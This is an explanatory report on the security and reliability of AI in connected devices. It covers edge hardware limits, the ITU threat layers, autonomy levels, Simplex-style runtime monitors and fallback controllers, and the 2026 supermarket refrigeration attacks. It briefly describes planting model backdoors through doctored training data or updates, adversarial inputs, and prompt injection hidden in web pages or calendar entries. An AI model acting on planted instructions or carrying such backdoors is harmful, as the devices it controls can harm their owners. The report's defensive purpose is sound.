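# Security and reliability risks of AI embedded in networked Internet of Things devices

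## What AI in a connected device is and where it can fail

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects that exchange data over a network, such as thermostats, security cameras, pumps, cars and heart monitors. Each senses the physical world, acts on it, or does both. An AI-enabled device is an IoT device whose behaviour depends on an AI model, whether the model runs on the device, on a nearby computer or in a distant data centre. *AI Upgrades the Internet of Things*, in Communications of the ACM, uses a narrower definition that requires sensors, a small computer that runs AI algorithms, and either a channel to other machines or a direct connection to an actuator, the part that moves or switches something, such as a motor, valve or lock. This excludes an ordinary lamp that a cloud assistant switches on and off. Anyone approving devices should include the lamp, because a wrong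 output from the assistant still turns it on.

Unlike a chatbot, which outputs text, an AI-enabled device can act on a mistake by closing a valve or unlocking a door. Manufacturers usually ship the same model in every unit, so an input that defeats one unit will probably defeat the others.

Two market research firms agree on the number of connected devices. IoT Analytics counted 21.1 billion at the end of 2025, 13% more than a year earlier, with 45% of them in businesses. The count in Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) is 21 billion, almost 60% of them consumer devices, with a forecast of 48 billion for 2035. (The forecast of a trillion more devices by 2035, which sometimes turns up instead, comes from Arm, a company that licenses the designs of many of the processors that would go into them.)

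It is harder to establish how many of these devices depend on AI. IoT Analytics estimates that fewer than 1%, or at most about 200 million, contain a dedicated AI accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. That figure omits devices that run small models on ordinary processors and devices controlled by a model in the cloud. Google alone put its home ecosystem at more than 800 million connected devices in October 2025, according to iAfrica's *Google Unveils AI-Powered Nest Devices, New Google Home Platform with Gemini*. Google's Gemini assistant does not control all of those devices, but the 1% figure clearly leaves out many that depend on AI.

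### One decision, from sensor to actuator

A camera might switch on a floodlight when somebody walks up the drive. Its image sensor turns light into a grid of numbers. Preprocessing software shrinks the grid and rescales the numbers to the range used in training. The model turns the grid into scores, for instance 0.91 for "this rectangle contains a person". A decision rule, often a line or two of ordinary code, compares the score with a threshold and issues a command, and a relay closes the circuit. Unless the designer adds a check, an error at any of these steps carries through to the floodlight.

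In *Is Low Power Enough?*, Lee, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) timed most of this path on two battery-powered cameras. One used the Apollo4 Plus, a very low-power chip with no accelerator, and the other used the STM32N6, which has a faster processor and a neural accelerator. Each camera woke, took a five-megapixel picture, stored it, ran an object detection model and sent the interesting part of the image by radio.

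| Stage | Apollo4 Plus | STM32N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wake from sleep | 0.002 s | 0.005 s |
| Capture image to memory | 1.0 s | 0.2 s |
| Write to memory card | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| Run the detection model | 17.1 s | 0.4 s |
| Send the cropped image | 1.9 s | 1.8 s |
| Whole observation (some stages overlap) | 25.2 s | 2.5 s |

A delay of 25 seconds would be acceptable for counting deer, but it is a failure for the floodlight, however accurate the model is, because the visitor has reached the door by then.

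Such devices send results instead of raw data because their radio links are slow. Sending the full five-megabyte picture over LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio link, would take about half an hour. Processing it on the device for one second and sending a two-kilobyte result takes under two seconds in total. But the recipient gets only what the model picked out, and cannot see what it missed unless the device also keeps the originals, as Lee and colleagues recommend.

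ITU's *Security threat analysis for artificial intelligence of things on devices* (2025), a technical report by the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes how work is usually divided among the device, the edge and the cloud. The device senses, acts and sends on only key results. The edge is a gateway or small server nearby, such as in a workshop or neighbourhood, which filters and combines data from dozens of devices and can make quick local decisions, such as adjusting a machine's settings. The cloud, in remote data centres, analyses data from many edges, trains models and sends new models and rules back down. This downward traffic deserves at least as much attention as the private data sent up, which buyers tend to worry about. A new model file changes how a device behaves, and the same file may go to every unit the manufacturer has sold.

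### What can go wrong inside the model

A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Running the model on new data, known as inference, means multiplying that data by the weights, layer after layer. An attacker who alters the weights in a device's memory can therefore change the device's behaviour without modifying its program.

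Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, commonly 8 instead of 32, so that the model fits on a small chip. In *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026), it shrinks the weights of MobileNetV2, an image classifier Google designed for phones, from 13.6 to 3.4 megabytes. The rounding slightly changes the outputs, so accuracy figures for the full-precision model do not exactly apply to the one in the device.

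An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong, often by a change that a person would overlook. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) describes cases such as altered traffic signs and spoofed environmental readings. The attacker needs access to whatever the sensor is pointed at, but may not need access to the device.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a sticker with a particular pattern. An attacker plants it during training by adding doctored examples to the data or, where many devices contribute updates to a shared model, by submitting doctored updates. Since the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent, it will pass an acceptance test on ordinary data.

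Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. For example, a detector trained on images taken in summer daylight may later have to process images that show snow, a new style of work uniform or the blur of a dirty lens. The supplier's accuracy figure then no longer applies, even though nobody has interfered with the detector.

The camera on the drive might miss a visitor who is wearing a pattern designed to defeat the detector, or one who is carrying a large umbrella. The first is a security failure because someone caused it deliberately, and the second is a reliability failure. The lamp receives the same result in both cases, but the two risks call for different evidence. A reliability test samples typical conditions and measures an error rate. An attacker looks for the rare input that fails and then uses it every time, so an error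 rate of one in ten thousand may reassure a buyer about the weather but is almost no guide to the risk from attackers.

AI assistants can fail on ordinary commands. Until an update in November 2026, Gemini sometimes lost the context when a user asked it to turn off the lights in a room and then said "turn them back on", according to Infobae's *Google mejora la velocidad y fluidez de Gemini para el Hogar* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Google Home si aggiorna* reports that, after another update that month, Gemini prompts the user with a short question when a command could apply to several devices, instead of guessing. A wrong guess is a nuisance with lamps but would matter more with a heater or a door lock.

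Some protections guard against both faults and attacks. Sen and Dasgupta distinguish security, which aims to prevent compromise, from resilience, which keeps a system working when prevention fails, whether the cause is a broken part, a lost connection or an intruder.

### Three arrangements and what each exposes

A microcontroller is a cheap chip, like the one in a smoke alarm, that combines a processor with a little memory. The microcontrollers Le and colleagues compare have between 256 kilobytes and 1 megabyte of on-chip working memory. MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs the MLPerf Tiny benchmark for this hardware, describes devices that can perform inference on less than 50 milliwatts, with networks typically under 100 kilobytes. The benchmark's models use between 0.1 and 10 millijoules per inference, according to *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025).

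Memory is the tighter limit. Even after quantization, MobileNetV2 needs 1.7 megabytes of working memory while it runs, about five times what a common 320-kilobyte chip offers, so designers use smaller models and coarser images, which reduces accuracy. The best image classifier that fitted the Apollo4 Plus, which has a lot of memory for its class, scored 62.0% on a standard photograph test. The STM32N6 had room for a model that scored 85.3%. Products with either level of accuracy may carry the same "AI detection" label.

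A small model on a microcontroller keeps its data on the device and works even when the network fails. But anyone who buys or steals the device can open it and try to read the model's weights from storage. Sen and Dasgupta point out that many microcontrollers also lack a full trusted execution environment, the isolated area of a larger chip that protects code and keys. Their limited memory leaves little room for encryption or logging, and even less for a second model to check the first.

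Cameras, vehicles and robots often carry a larger perception model, which locates and labels objects in sensor data. Mid-range boards draw 5 to 25 watts and run a full operating system, typically Linux. High-end hardware includes products such as NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots with 128 gigabytes of memory and a 130-watt power limit (Maheshwari, 2025, *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*). It has roughly half a million times as much memory as the smallest microcontroller in the comparison by Le and colleagues.

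More computing power improves accuracy, but the model is still exposed to its surroundings. Everything in front of the lens is an input, so a stranger with a printed sign can influence the model without a password or a network connection. The device also has the software flaws of any Linux computer. In a moving vehicle or robot arm, there is often no time for a person to review an output before the machine acts on it.

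A cloud language model can operate devices that contain no AI. Such models produce text and, as Amazon explains, do not inherently support APIs, the interfaces that let one program send commands to another. For its Alexa+ assistant, Amazon therefore built "experts", bundles of interfaces and instructions that each handle one type of task, such as smart-home control. Amazon says they connect to tens of thousands of services and devices. *Empowering Service Providers and Hardware Partners with Gemini for Home* (Akella, 2026) reports that Google's equivalent interfaces give access to hundreds of millions of devices. Users can now describe an event in plain words and have Gemini start a household routine when a camera detects it, according to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. TecnoAndroid reported that Google has also expanded the range of devices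 that other companies' assistants can operate through a connection called Google Home MCP, and that those assistants can create routines too.

The exposed parts here are the user's account, the provider's servers and everything the model reads. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or calendar entry that the model can mistake for an instruction. The function stops working during a network outage, and an intrusion or a bad update at the provider may affect every connected home on the same day. An advantage of central control is that the provider can repair the model for everybody at once, as Google did with the forgotten lights, whereas microcontrollers in the field must each receive the new file.

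Some products combine these arrangements. A camera that detects people locally and sends the clip to a cloud model for a description has the risks of both.

### The ITU's list of threats

The ITU's non-binding report of December 2025 sorts the threats into three groups. One group is common to all IoT devices and includes default passwords, unencrypted traffic, malware introduced through suppliers, and unmaintained devices. The 2026 attacks on refrigeration equipment belong in this group. Another is common to all AI systems and includes poisoned training data, adversarial inputs, backdoors, and model extraction, in which an attacker collects a model's answers and trains an imitation on them. The third group contains threats that, according to the ITU, arise from combining AI and IoT, and the report arranges these in five layers.

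| Layer | What belongs to it | An example from the ITU report |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Sensors, actuators, chips | A strong magnetic field distorts a current sensor in a power grid, and the model orders a needless power cut |
| System | Operating system, software that runs the model | Several applications run models at once on one device and compete for its limited resources |
| Data | Collection, cleaning and storage on the device | Electrical interference or bad weather adds noise to the readings, and the model's results suffer |
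| Network | Links between device, edge and cloud | An attacker intercepts a model file on its way to the device and copies it |
| Application | Model outputs that lead to real-world actions | A model compressed to fit the device becomes easier to fool with adversarial inputs |

The magnetic field example is the strongest reason to treat AI in connected devices as a separate subject. A meter that only records would store a false number, which somebody might later correct, but a model that acts on the false reading turns off the power.

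The scheme is usable as a checklist, but its categories overlap. The ITU defines the system layer as isolated from outside nodes, yet illustrates it with a network attack: a man-in-the-middle attack on traffic control, in which an intruder tampers with messages in transit. The report also rates the risk of malicious firmware, the built-in software that operates a device's hardware, as relatively low for ordinary IoT devices because most have closed architectures. This is hard to reconcile with its list of general IoT threats, which includes malware introduced during manufacture, installation or upgrades.

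A larger gap is that the ITU's threat lists omit prompt injection, and it treats AI agents as a separate technology that may work alongside connected devices. A company that buys a language-model controller for a building could work through all five layers without encountering prompt injection, the attack most specific to that kind of product.

The report also uses "threat" more broadly than people usually do. The ITU adopts the international standard definition, a potential cause of an unwanted incident, which covers accidents as well as attacks. The report therefore lists model theft alongside an interrupted download that leaves the device running an old version. Encryption would hinder the theft but would not prevent the interrupted download.

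The ITU report's main limitation is that it lists threats without ranking them. It includes both duplicate records in a data set and false power cuts, but gives no figures on how often any of these threats has occurred or how much damage followed. A reader who can afford to fix only three of twenty problems cannot use the report to choose which three. That choice depends on the product, mostly on how much harm its actuator can do and how many people can access its inputs.

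## Deciding what the AI may control and what happens when it fails

The harm an AI-enabled device can do depends largely on what its model may switch, open or heat without approval. Designers often set these permissions unintentionally when they choose which commands the model's output can trigger. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy should be a deliberate choice, separate from its capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. The paper is about software agents, but the point applies equally to devices such as pumps and door locks, whose suppliers may cite better accuracy as a reason to remove a check.

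### Four levels of authority

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of automation back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea work. Four levels are enough for most connected devices.

| Authority | Speed | Staffing | Harm it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise only: a person carries out or rejects each recommendation | Minutes or slower | A reviewer for every decision | Severe or irreversible, but slow to develop |
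| Act within fixed limits | As fast as the equipment allows | Engineers to set the limits, then occasional audits | Any harm that limits on the actuator can rule out |
| Act freely with a veto: a person watches and can stop the device | Fast, if the harm develops slowly enough for the person to react | Someone on watch whenever the device runs | Moderate or reversible |
| Act freely | As fast as the equipment allows | None | Trivial |

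Limiting an AI to giving advice stops working as a safeguard when there is too much advice for people to review. If ten thousand freezers each produced one recommendation an hour and each review took thirty seconds, the operator would need about 83 reviewers on duty day and night. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a milder version of this problem in Google's data centres. From 2016 an AI recommended cooling settings and staff applied them by hand, but staff found that this took too much effort and supervision. By 2018 the AI was sending its commands directly, based on a new snapshot of the sensors every five minutes.

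Google put limits on this extra authority. Engineers narrowed the range within which the AI could optimise, and each data centre's local control system checked every command against its own limits. Operators could also switch the plant back to conventional rules at any time. Google reported energy savings of 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local checks rejected a command, which is the figure someone approving such a system would most want.

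A veto is useful only if the person who holds it has a working control and enough time to use it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft ordered a recovery three times by radio, but the student could not hear. During the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

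Suppliers also use the phrase "human oversight" loosely. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, applies a scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) under two rules. The person harmed never counts as the human in the loop, even if they are a householder who could have unplugged the device. A threshold that software applies to every output does not count as human review either. Under these rules, a device that acts within fixed limits has no human oversight at the moment it acts. It may still be safer than a device watched by an inattentive person, but the approver should judge it by its limits.

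One device can have several levels of autonomy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, would pre-authorise only reversible actions with limited consequences, subject to a real-time veto and a later audit of a sample of actions. On that principle, a building controller might dim lights freely and adjust the heating within limits, but only propose unlocking an outside door. Confirmation prompts for language-model assistants work the same way, and the Pentagon's advisers also treat autonomy as authority that someone has delegated and limited.

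### How a fallback controller takes over

Fixed limits need a mechanism that enforces them even when the model fails. The usual one is the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance. It pairs the untrusted AI controller with a fallback controller simple enough to verify, and a monitor decides which one operates the equipment. In the version Hobbs and colleagues describe, one cycle runs as follows.

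1. The AI controller reads the sensors and issues a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the equipment would reach if the command went through.
3. It checks whether that state lies inside the safe region, meaning the states from which the fallback controller can always keep the equipment within its limits.
4. If so, the command passes unchanged. If not, the switch discards it and connects the fallback controller.
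5. The fallback controller keeps control until a return condition holds.

The safe region is smaller than the set of states that look acceptable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It has not crashed yet, but the crash can no longer be prevented. A car that brakes at a constant rate is safe only while the square of its speed is at most twice the braking rate times the distance to the wall. With hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car at 100 miles per hour needs about 125 metres to stop, so the monitor has to act at or before that distance. *Certified Control* (2021) calls the smaller, safe set the recovery region and uses its boundary as the switching condition.

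According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the fallback controller does not have to do the AI's job and needs only a simple, verified way to keep or restore safety, such as stopping a robot. The same work distinguishes switching to the fallback from shielding, in which the monitor corrects an unsafe command and leaves the AI in charge. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that when the fallback is too complex to verify in advance, checks during operation can replace that proof. The system keeps the last plan that passed the checks and follows it if no newer plan passes.

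A major advantage for devices that receive updates is that engineers need not repeat the safety proof when the model changes, because the proof does not depend on the model. Hobbs and colleagues warn against using this as an excuse to install a model that nobody trusts.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the design into a small rover. One chip ran two isolated virtual computers. The AI side had the camera and internet connection. The safe side had no internet access and controlled the motors and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. As the rover neared an obstacle, the safe side capped its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop came within one 100-millisecond cycle.

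The researchers then simulated an attack by doubling the speed that the neural network could command. The rover swerved more, but the caps took effect near the walls and it finished the 20-metre course without an emergency stop. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the attack was a multiplier that the researchers had built in, as they acknowledge, and nobody tried to break the isolation between the two sides.

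In the other test system, a balancing pendulum, the monitor computed an instability index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which recovery was certain. It took control from the AI when the index reached 1 and gave it back only when the index fell below 0.1. With a single threshold, the two controllers could have alternated rapidly, which wears out actuators and can itself destabilise the equipment. A late command can be as harmful as a wrong one, and the slowest exchange with the neural network took 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle, so the monitor also checked that each command was fresh.

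### Where the monitor stops helping

All of this requires a precise definition of "safe". *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies the switching logic as the key challenge, because the designer must clearly separate safe states from unsafe ones. A designer can do this for distance to a wall, but not for a camera's judgement that the person at the door is the owner, because the lock is in the same physical state whether the judgement is right or wrong. A monitor can still enforce conditions, such as requiring a code to unlock the door at night, but it cannot tell whether the camera identified the right person.

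Even where the region exists, engineers usually know only a cautious approximation of it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that how closely the approximation matches the true region limits how freely the AI may act. If the approximation is too small, the monitor keeps interrupting harmless behaviour, and users may turn it off. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably do this to the F-16 system after a single false pull-up. A monitor that can observe only part of the equipment's state has to be more cautious still, although *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) cites work in which better estimates of the hidden part allowed looser limits.

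According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), another weakness is that most such filters check for immediate dangers like collisions but not whether an accepted command leaves later goals achievable. For example, a vehicle can avoid every obstacle but run out of charge before it arrives.

The most important failure for security is a monitor that relies on the same sensor as the model. In the ITU's example of a magnetic field that distorts a current sensor, a monitor reading that sensor would not flag the needless power cut. Installing two identical sensors may not help, since the same magnet can distort both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor, which are less likely to fail together. Nesti and colleagues partly did this by keeping camera images out of the safe side, but both sides still relied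 on the same lidar. Simple plausibility checks catch a dead sensor or a wild value but miss a false reading within the normal range. A later section covers how to detect such readings.

### What the security agencies advise

Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, freezers and power lines. The main official advice on adding AI to it is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is voluntary and addresses owners of critical infrastructure, but its definition of operational technology also includes building management, fire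 control and door access systems, so many ordinary buyers of connected devices can use it.

The agencies' firmest statement is that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI can fabricate plausible but false information. They also want owners to limit active control by any AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. In their example of acceptable use, a model with read-only access to equipment data predicts when a machine will need maintenance, and staff decide what to do.

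The agencies ask for mechanisms that return each AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails. Owners should define the thresholds that trigger the change, keep a record of a known good state, and include in their incident plans how to bypass or replace the AI. Manual control also requires people who can still run the plant by hand, and the agencies warn that reliance on AI erodes that skill. They suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, including vibration or voltage readings and their own senses.

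Several recommendations belong in a purchase contract. The operator, not the vendor, should control when AI features are on. Buyers should ask whether the product works without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. If a model runs outside the plant, the plant should push data to it so that the AI service has no standing connection into the control network.

The guidance is weaker on how to choose a level of authority. It gives no thresholds, and it uses "human in the loop" for anything from a person approving each change to automatic triggers that call a person in. The agencies also list, among current uses, small models that help local controllers balance loads or maintain a safe state, but they do not explain how these uses fit their advice to limit active control. Because nobody can approve commands several times a second, the advice for a fast process amounts to keeping the AI out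 of the control loop or using it only with limits and a fallback.

### Worked example: an AI that tunes a freezer

Suppose a supermarket freezer normally holds −18°C, and an AI adjusts the target temperature, or setpoint, between −22°C and −16°C so that the freezer cools more when electricity is cheap and less when it is expensive. The fallback controller is an ordinary thermostat set to −18°C that defrosts on a timer. (These figures are illustrative.) Hobbs and colleagues advise designers to ask first whether a simple controller would do the whole job. It would for one household freezer, but a chain with thousands of cabinets might save enough on electricity by using AI to justify the extra parts.

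**The model makes an error.** It misreads a price feed and outputs a setpoint of −8°C. A limiter, a few lines of code in the freezer's controller, replaces this with −16°C. If no output arrives for fifteen minutes, the thermostat takes over at −18°C.

A freezer must regularly stop its compressor and heat the cooling coil to remove frost. Defrosting uses energy, so its timing is an obvious thing to let the AI choose. If the model starts a defrost and never ends it, the heater warms the food while the setpoint stays at −18°C, well within the limits. A limiter that noticed the rising air temperature and lowered the setpoint to −22°C would not help, because the compressor stays off during a defrost whatever the setpoint. The limiter must therefore be able to end the defrost itself.

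The monitor must also stop a defrost early enough, because the air keeps warming afterwards while the meltwater drains and the compressor chills the coil. If the air warms by 0.1°C a minute during the defrost and for ten minutes afterwards, stopping at −16°C lets it reach −15°C. To keep the peak at −16°C, the monitor has to stop the defrost at −17°C. That allows ten minutes of heating if the air started at −18°C and fifty if it started at −22°C.

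A temperature limit alone does not catch the opposite error, in which the model never defrosts. The freezer saves energy and stays within range for days while ice blocks the coil. By the time the air warms past −17°C and the thermostat takes over, it can no longer cool the freezer. The controller therefore also needs time limits: a maximum length for each defrost, a minimum gap between defrosts and a maximum period without one.

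**An attacker controls the model's output.** The attacker may have stolen a cloud account or tampered with a model file. The limiter treats these commands like mistaken ones, so the food stays frozen, but an attacker can choose the worst sequence of permitted commands. Holding every cabinet at −16°C before a hot afternoon removes the margin for a door left open. Swinging the setpoint back and forth across its range wears out compressors. If thousands of freezers receive the same command in the same minute, their compressors start together and strain the local grid.

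Designers can limit how fast the setpoint moves and how long it stays at the warm end, and can add a random delay in each unit. If an attacker deliberately trips the monitor, the freezer runs at −18°C like an ordinary one. The worst outcome is then about a higher electricity bill, as long as the attacker cannot also falsify the temperature probe's readings.

**An attacker takes over the controller that enforces the limits.** The limiter, the defrost timer and the fallback thermostat are all code on the same controller. An intruder who can change that code can raise the −16°C limit to +5°C, run the heater and show staff a reading of −18°C. Improving the AI or its monitor would not help, and the intruder need not touch the AI. The 2026 attacks on refrigeration equipment, discussed in the next section, are a reason to plan for this.

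The freezer needs a limiter separate from the controller, with its own temperature probe and power supply, no network connection, and settings that people can change only by hand at the cabinet. Cutting the power would be enough for an oven, but a freezer without power thaws, so the limiter must be able to stop the heating and start the cooling. One of its contacts is wired in series with the defrost heater and can break that circuit whatever the controller commands. Another is wired in parallel with the controller's compressor relay and can start the compressor when the controller fails to.

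The limiter might trip at −15°C, just outside the working range. The ordinary monitor should have acted long before then, so a trip also means that the main controller has failed. Staff learn of this through an alarm that does not pass through that controller. The limiter cannot repair a compressor that the attacker has already ruined by rapid switching, so the compressor needs a hardware timer that enforces a rest between starts. The limiter can lose its independence if the manufacturer later connects it to the network so that technicians can adjust it remotely, because an intruder may then be able to adjust it too.

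## Closing the ordinary weaknesses of a connected device

The freezer example ended with an intruder taking over the controller itself. In October 2026 intruders did this at about 700 sites in France in one night, using the controllers' existing functions. Nobody has found evidence that AI was involved, so the attacks show how much damage network access alone can do.

A typical break-in begins with a search. Shodan and Censys are search engines for devices that answer on the public internet, and an attacker can use them to list the control panels of a given make. In Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire*, Muhammad Yahya Patel of the security company Huntress points out that attackers can therefore start from a technology instead of a chosen victim. This means they can find any business with an exposed device, even one of little value. The attacker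 then tries the factory password or a published flaw that the owner never patched. Whatever works on one device usually works on others with the same settings, so a script can repeat it down the list.

This routine also builds botnets, networks of hijacked devices that one operator controls. Mirai, the best-known example, spread in 2016 by trying about sixty factory-set usernames and passwords on cameras, video recorders and home routers. Its operators used the devices to flood other people's servers with traffic. Few owners noticed, because the cameras kept working. An infection does more harm to the owner of an AI-enabled device, because the malware takes limited processing power and memory that the model needs. A camera that normally detects a visitor in two seconds may take ten.

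### The refrigeration attacks of 2026

Supermarkets have good reasons to connect their fridges. European food-safety rules require time-stamped temperature records and an alarm, and a connection lets technicians fix faults remotely, as Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* explains. A central controller in each shop typically has a web page where staff can change temperatures and defrost schedules for every cabinet.

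Danfoss, the Danish manufacturer of many of these controllers, had already described similar attacks in October 2025, according to Diario TI's *Un ataque informático rompe la cadena de frío en supermercados de Francia* (2026). Those attacks hit 16 supermarkets in Russia and 40 shops in Israel in 2022. Danfoss said the Israeli shops had lacked an adequate firewall or VPN, an encrypted connection that admits only authorised users.

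In August 2026, food spoiled overnight in grocery stores on US military bases. *Is Someone Hacking DoD Refrigerators?* (Schneier, 2026) listed six bases that had announced outages, from Fort Irwin in California to Naval Station Newport in Rhode Island. Schneier suspected hackers but called this speculation, and a faulty update or a mistake by a shared contractor could also have caused the outages. Military investigators are still looking into them. As of 9 November, the Pentagon had not confirmed that a cyberattack caused them, according to MTPR's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

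The attack in France came on the night of 11 October. Most of the 700 sites were supermarkets, of which France has about 10,000, but the intruders also reached butchers, a slaughterhouse and food factories. At least 15 fires broke out, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. The intruders mainly forced long defrosts. DomainTools' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) describes a shop in Gradignan, near Bordeaux, where they reportedly stretched a defrost to eight hours and the temperature reached about 50°C.

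The intruders also changed target temperatures. Near Bordeaux, a technician saw several settings change every second, which suggests the intruders were using a script. One freezer's target went from −22°C to 150°C, and the controller accepted it, although no freezer should be set that high. The limits on setpoint and defrost length in the freezer example would have blocked both this command and the eight-hour defrost, unless the intruders could change the limits too.

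Estimates of the losses are rough. Two shops in Haguenau, Alsace, together lost goods worth €270,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. At that rate, 700 sites would have lost about €95 million, which is probably too high because some were small butchers. Press reports give "tens of millions of euros" but disagree about what the figure covers. The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026) presents it as one chain's loss in a day, while The Straits Times presents it as one supermarket owner's estimate for the whole country.

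In a statement in Global Security Mag's *incident de sécurité ciblant les contrôleurs à distance des installations de réfrigération* (2026), France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, identified the compromised controllers as Danfoss's AK-SM and AK-SC series and the xweb systems sold under the Copeland and Dixell brands. Copeland, a US company, owns Dixell.

Three weeks later, on the night of 1 November, intruders attacked again, forcing defrosts in Belgian supermarkets and raising freezer settings to 50°C in Sweden. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) lists nine affected countries: Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden. DomainTools adds Germany and Romania. The attack hit far fewer shops than in October, at least 115 in seven of these countries according to UA.News' *Хакери атакували холодильні системи у восьми країнах Європи*, which summarises a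 Fortune report.

The second wave also reached cold rooms at three sites of the French national blood service. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026) gives a temperature of 110°C, but this was probably a setting that the rooms never reached, since the service reported losing no blood products. DomainTools credits independent monitoring for the lack of losses. The incident is the best real-world support for the freezer example's advice to give the alarm a path that does not pass through the main controller.

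#### Who did it, and how they got in

On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for the October attack. Officials cited the attackers' servers, similarities to the unit's earlier intrusions and traces of Farsi. An impostor could plant the Farsi, and the server evidence, which is probably the strongest, is hard for outsiders to check. Two pro-Russian groups had already claimed the attacks in a video, but it contained only details that had appeared in the press. Romania's cybersecurity director did not suspect a state at all. Nobody has formally attributed the November wave or the US outages.

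Accounts of the method also conflict. Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, told the French Senate that the intruders had not used the published flaws in Danfoss controllers. He blamed basic failings, such as weak passwords and equipment exposed directly to the internet. Britain's cyber minister, Liz Lloyd, attributed the French attack to known vulnerabilities, and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont attributed the November wave to the same flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*. ANSSI investigated the French sites, so its account deserves more weight for October. The difference matters to owners because a patch fixes a software flaw but not a weak password. Taking the controller off the public internet would have stopped either method.

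Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace and Paul Chichester of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) both said AI was not involved in the attacks reported in Business Standard's *European supermarket fridges hit by cyberattacks again*. Carignan said the techniques "did not require it".

### One flaw, 7,000 robot vacuums

A shop owner could have prevented the refrigeration attacks by disconnecting a controller, but owners of the Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese drone manufacturer DJI, could disconnect it only by giving up its remote functions. In February 2026 it emerged that a single authorisation flaw, found with the help of an AI coding assistant, exposed about 7,000 Romos in 24 countries.

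A service for connected devices needs both authentication, which establishes who a user is, and authorisation, which establishes what that user may do. When a phone app requests the map from robot 4,512, the server must check that the user has logged in and that the robot belongs to them. Without the second check, any customer with a valid login can request maps from other people's robots. Strong passwords don't prevent this, because the attacker uses a genuine account.

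The server must check whether an account is allowed to access a device, because a user can alter the app on their own phone. For a device with AI features, this check must cover everything the service can do, including live video, commands and model updates. A buyer can test the basic case by registering two devices to separate accounts and trying to reach the second device from the first account. The manufacturer should run this test on every request type before each release.

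### What to do first

**Owners need an inventory of their connected devices**, because they cannot disconnect or patch devices they do not know they have. It should list each device's model, firmware version, location, the person responsible and every way someone can reach it from outside. For an AI-enabled device, it should also give the version of the AI model, which may change separately from the firmware. In autumn 2026, British retailers had to trace controllers made by Resource Data Management (RDM) in a hurry after researchers found a serious flaw in them. Cybernews' *Covert operation saves tens of thousands of UK fridges from rogue hackers* describes staff working evenings and weekends to take thousands of the controllers off the open internet, some of them by hand.

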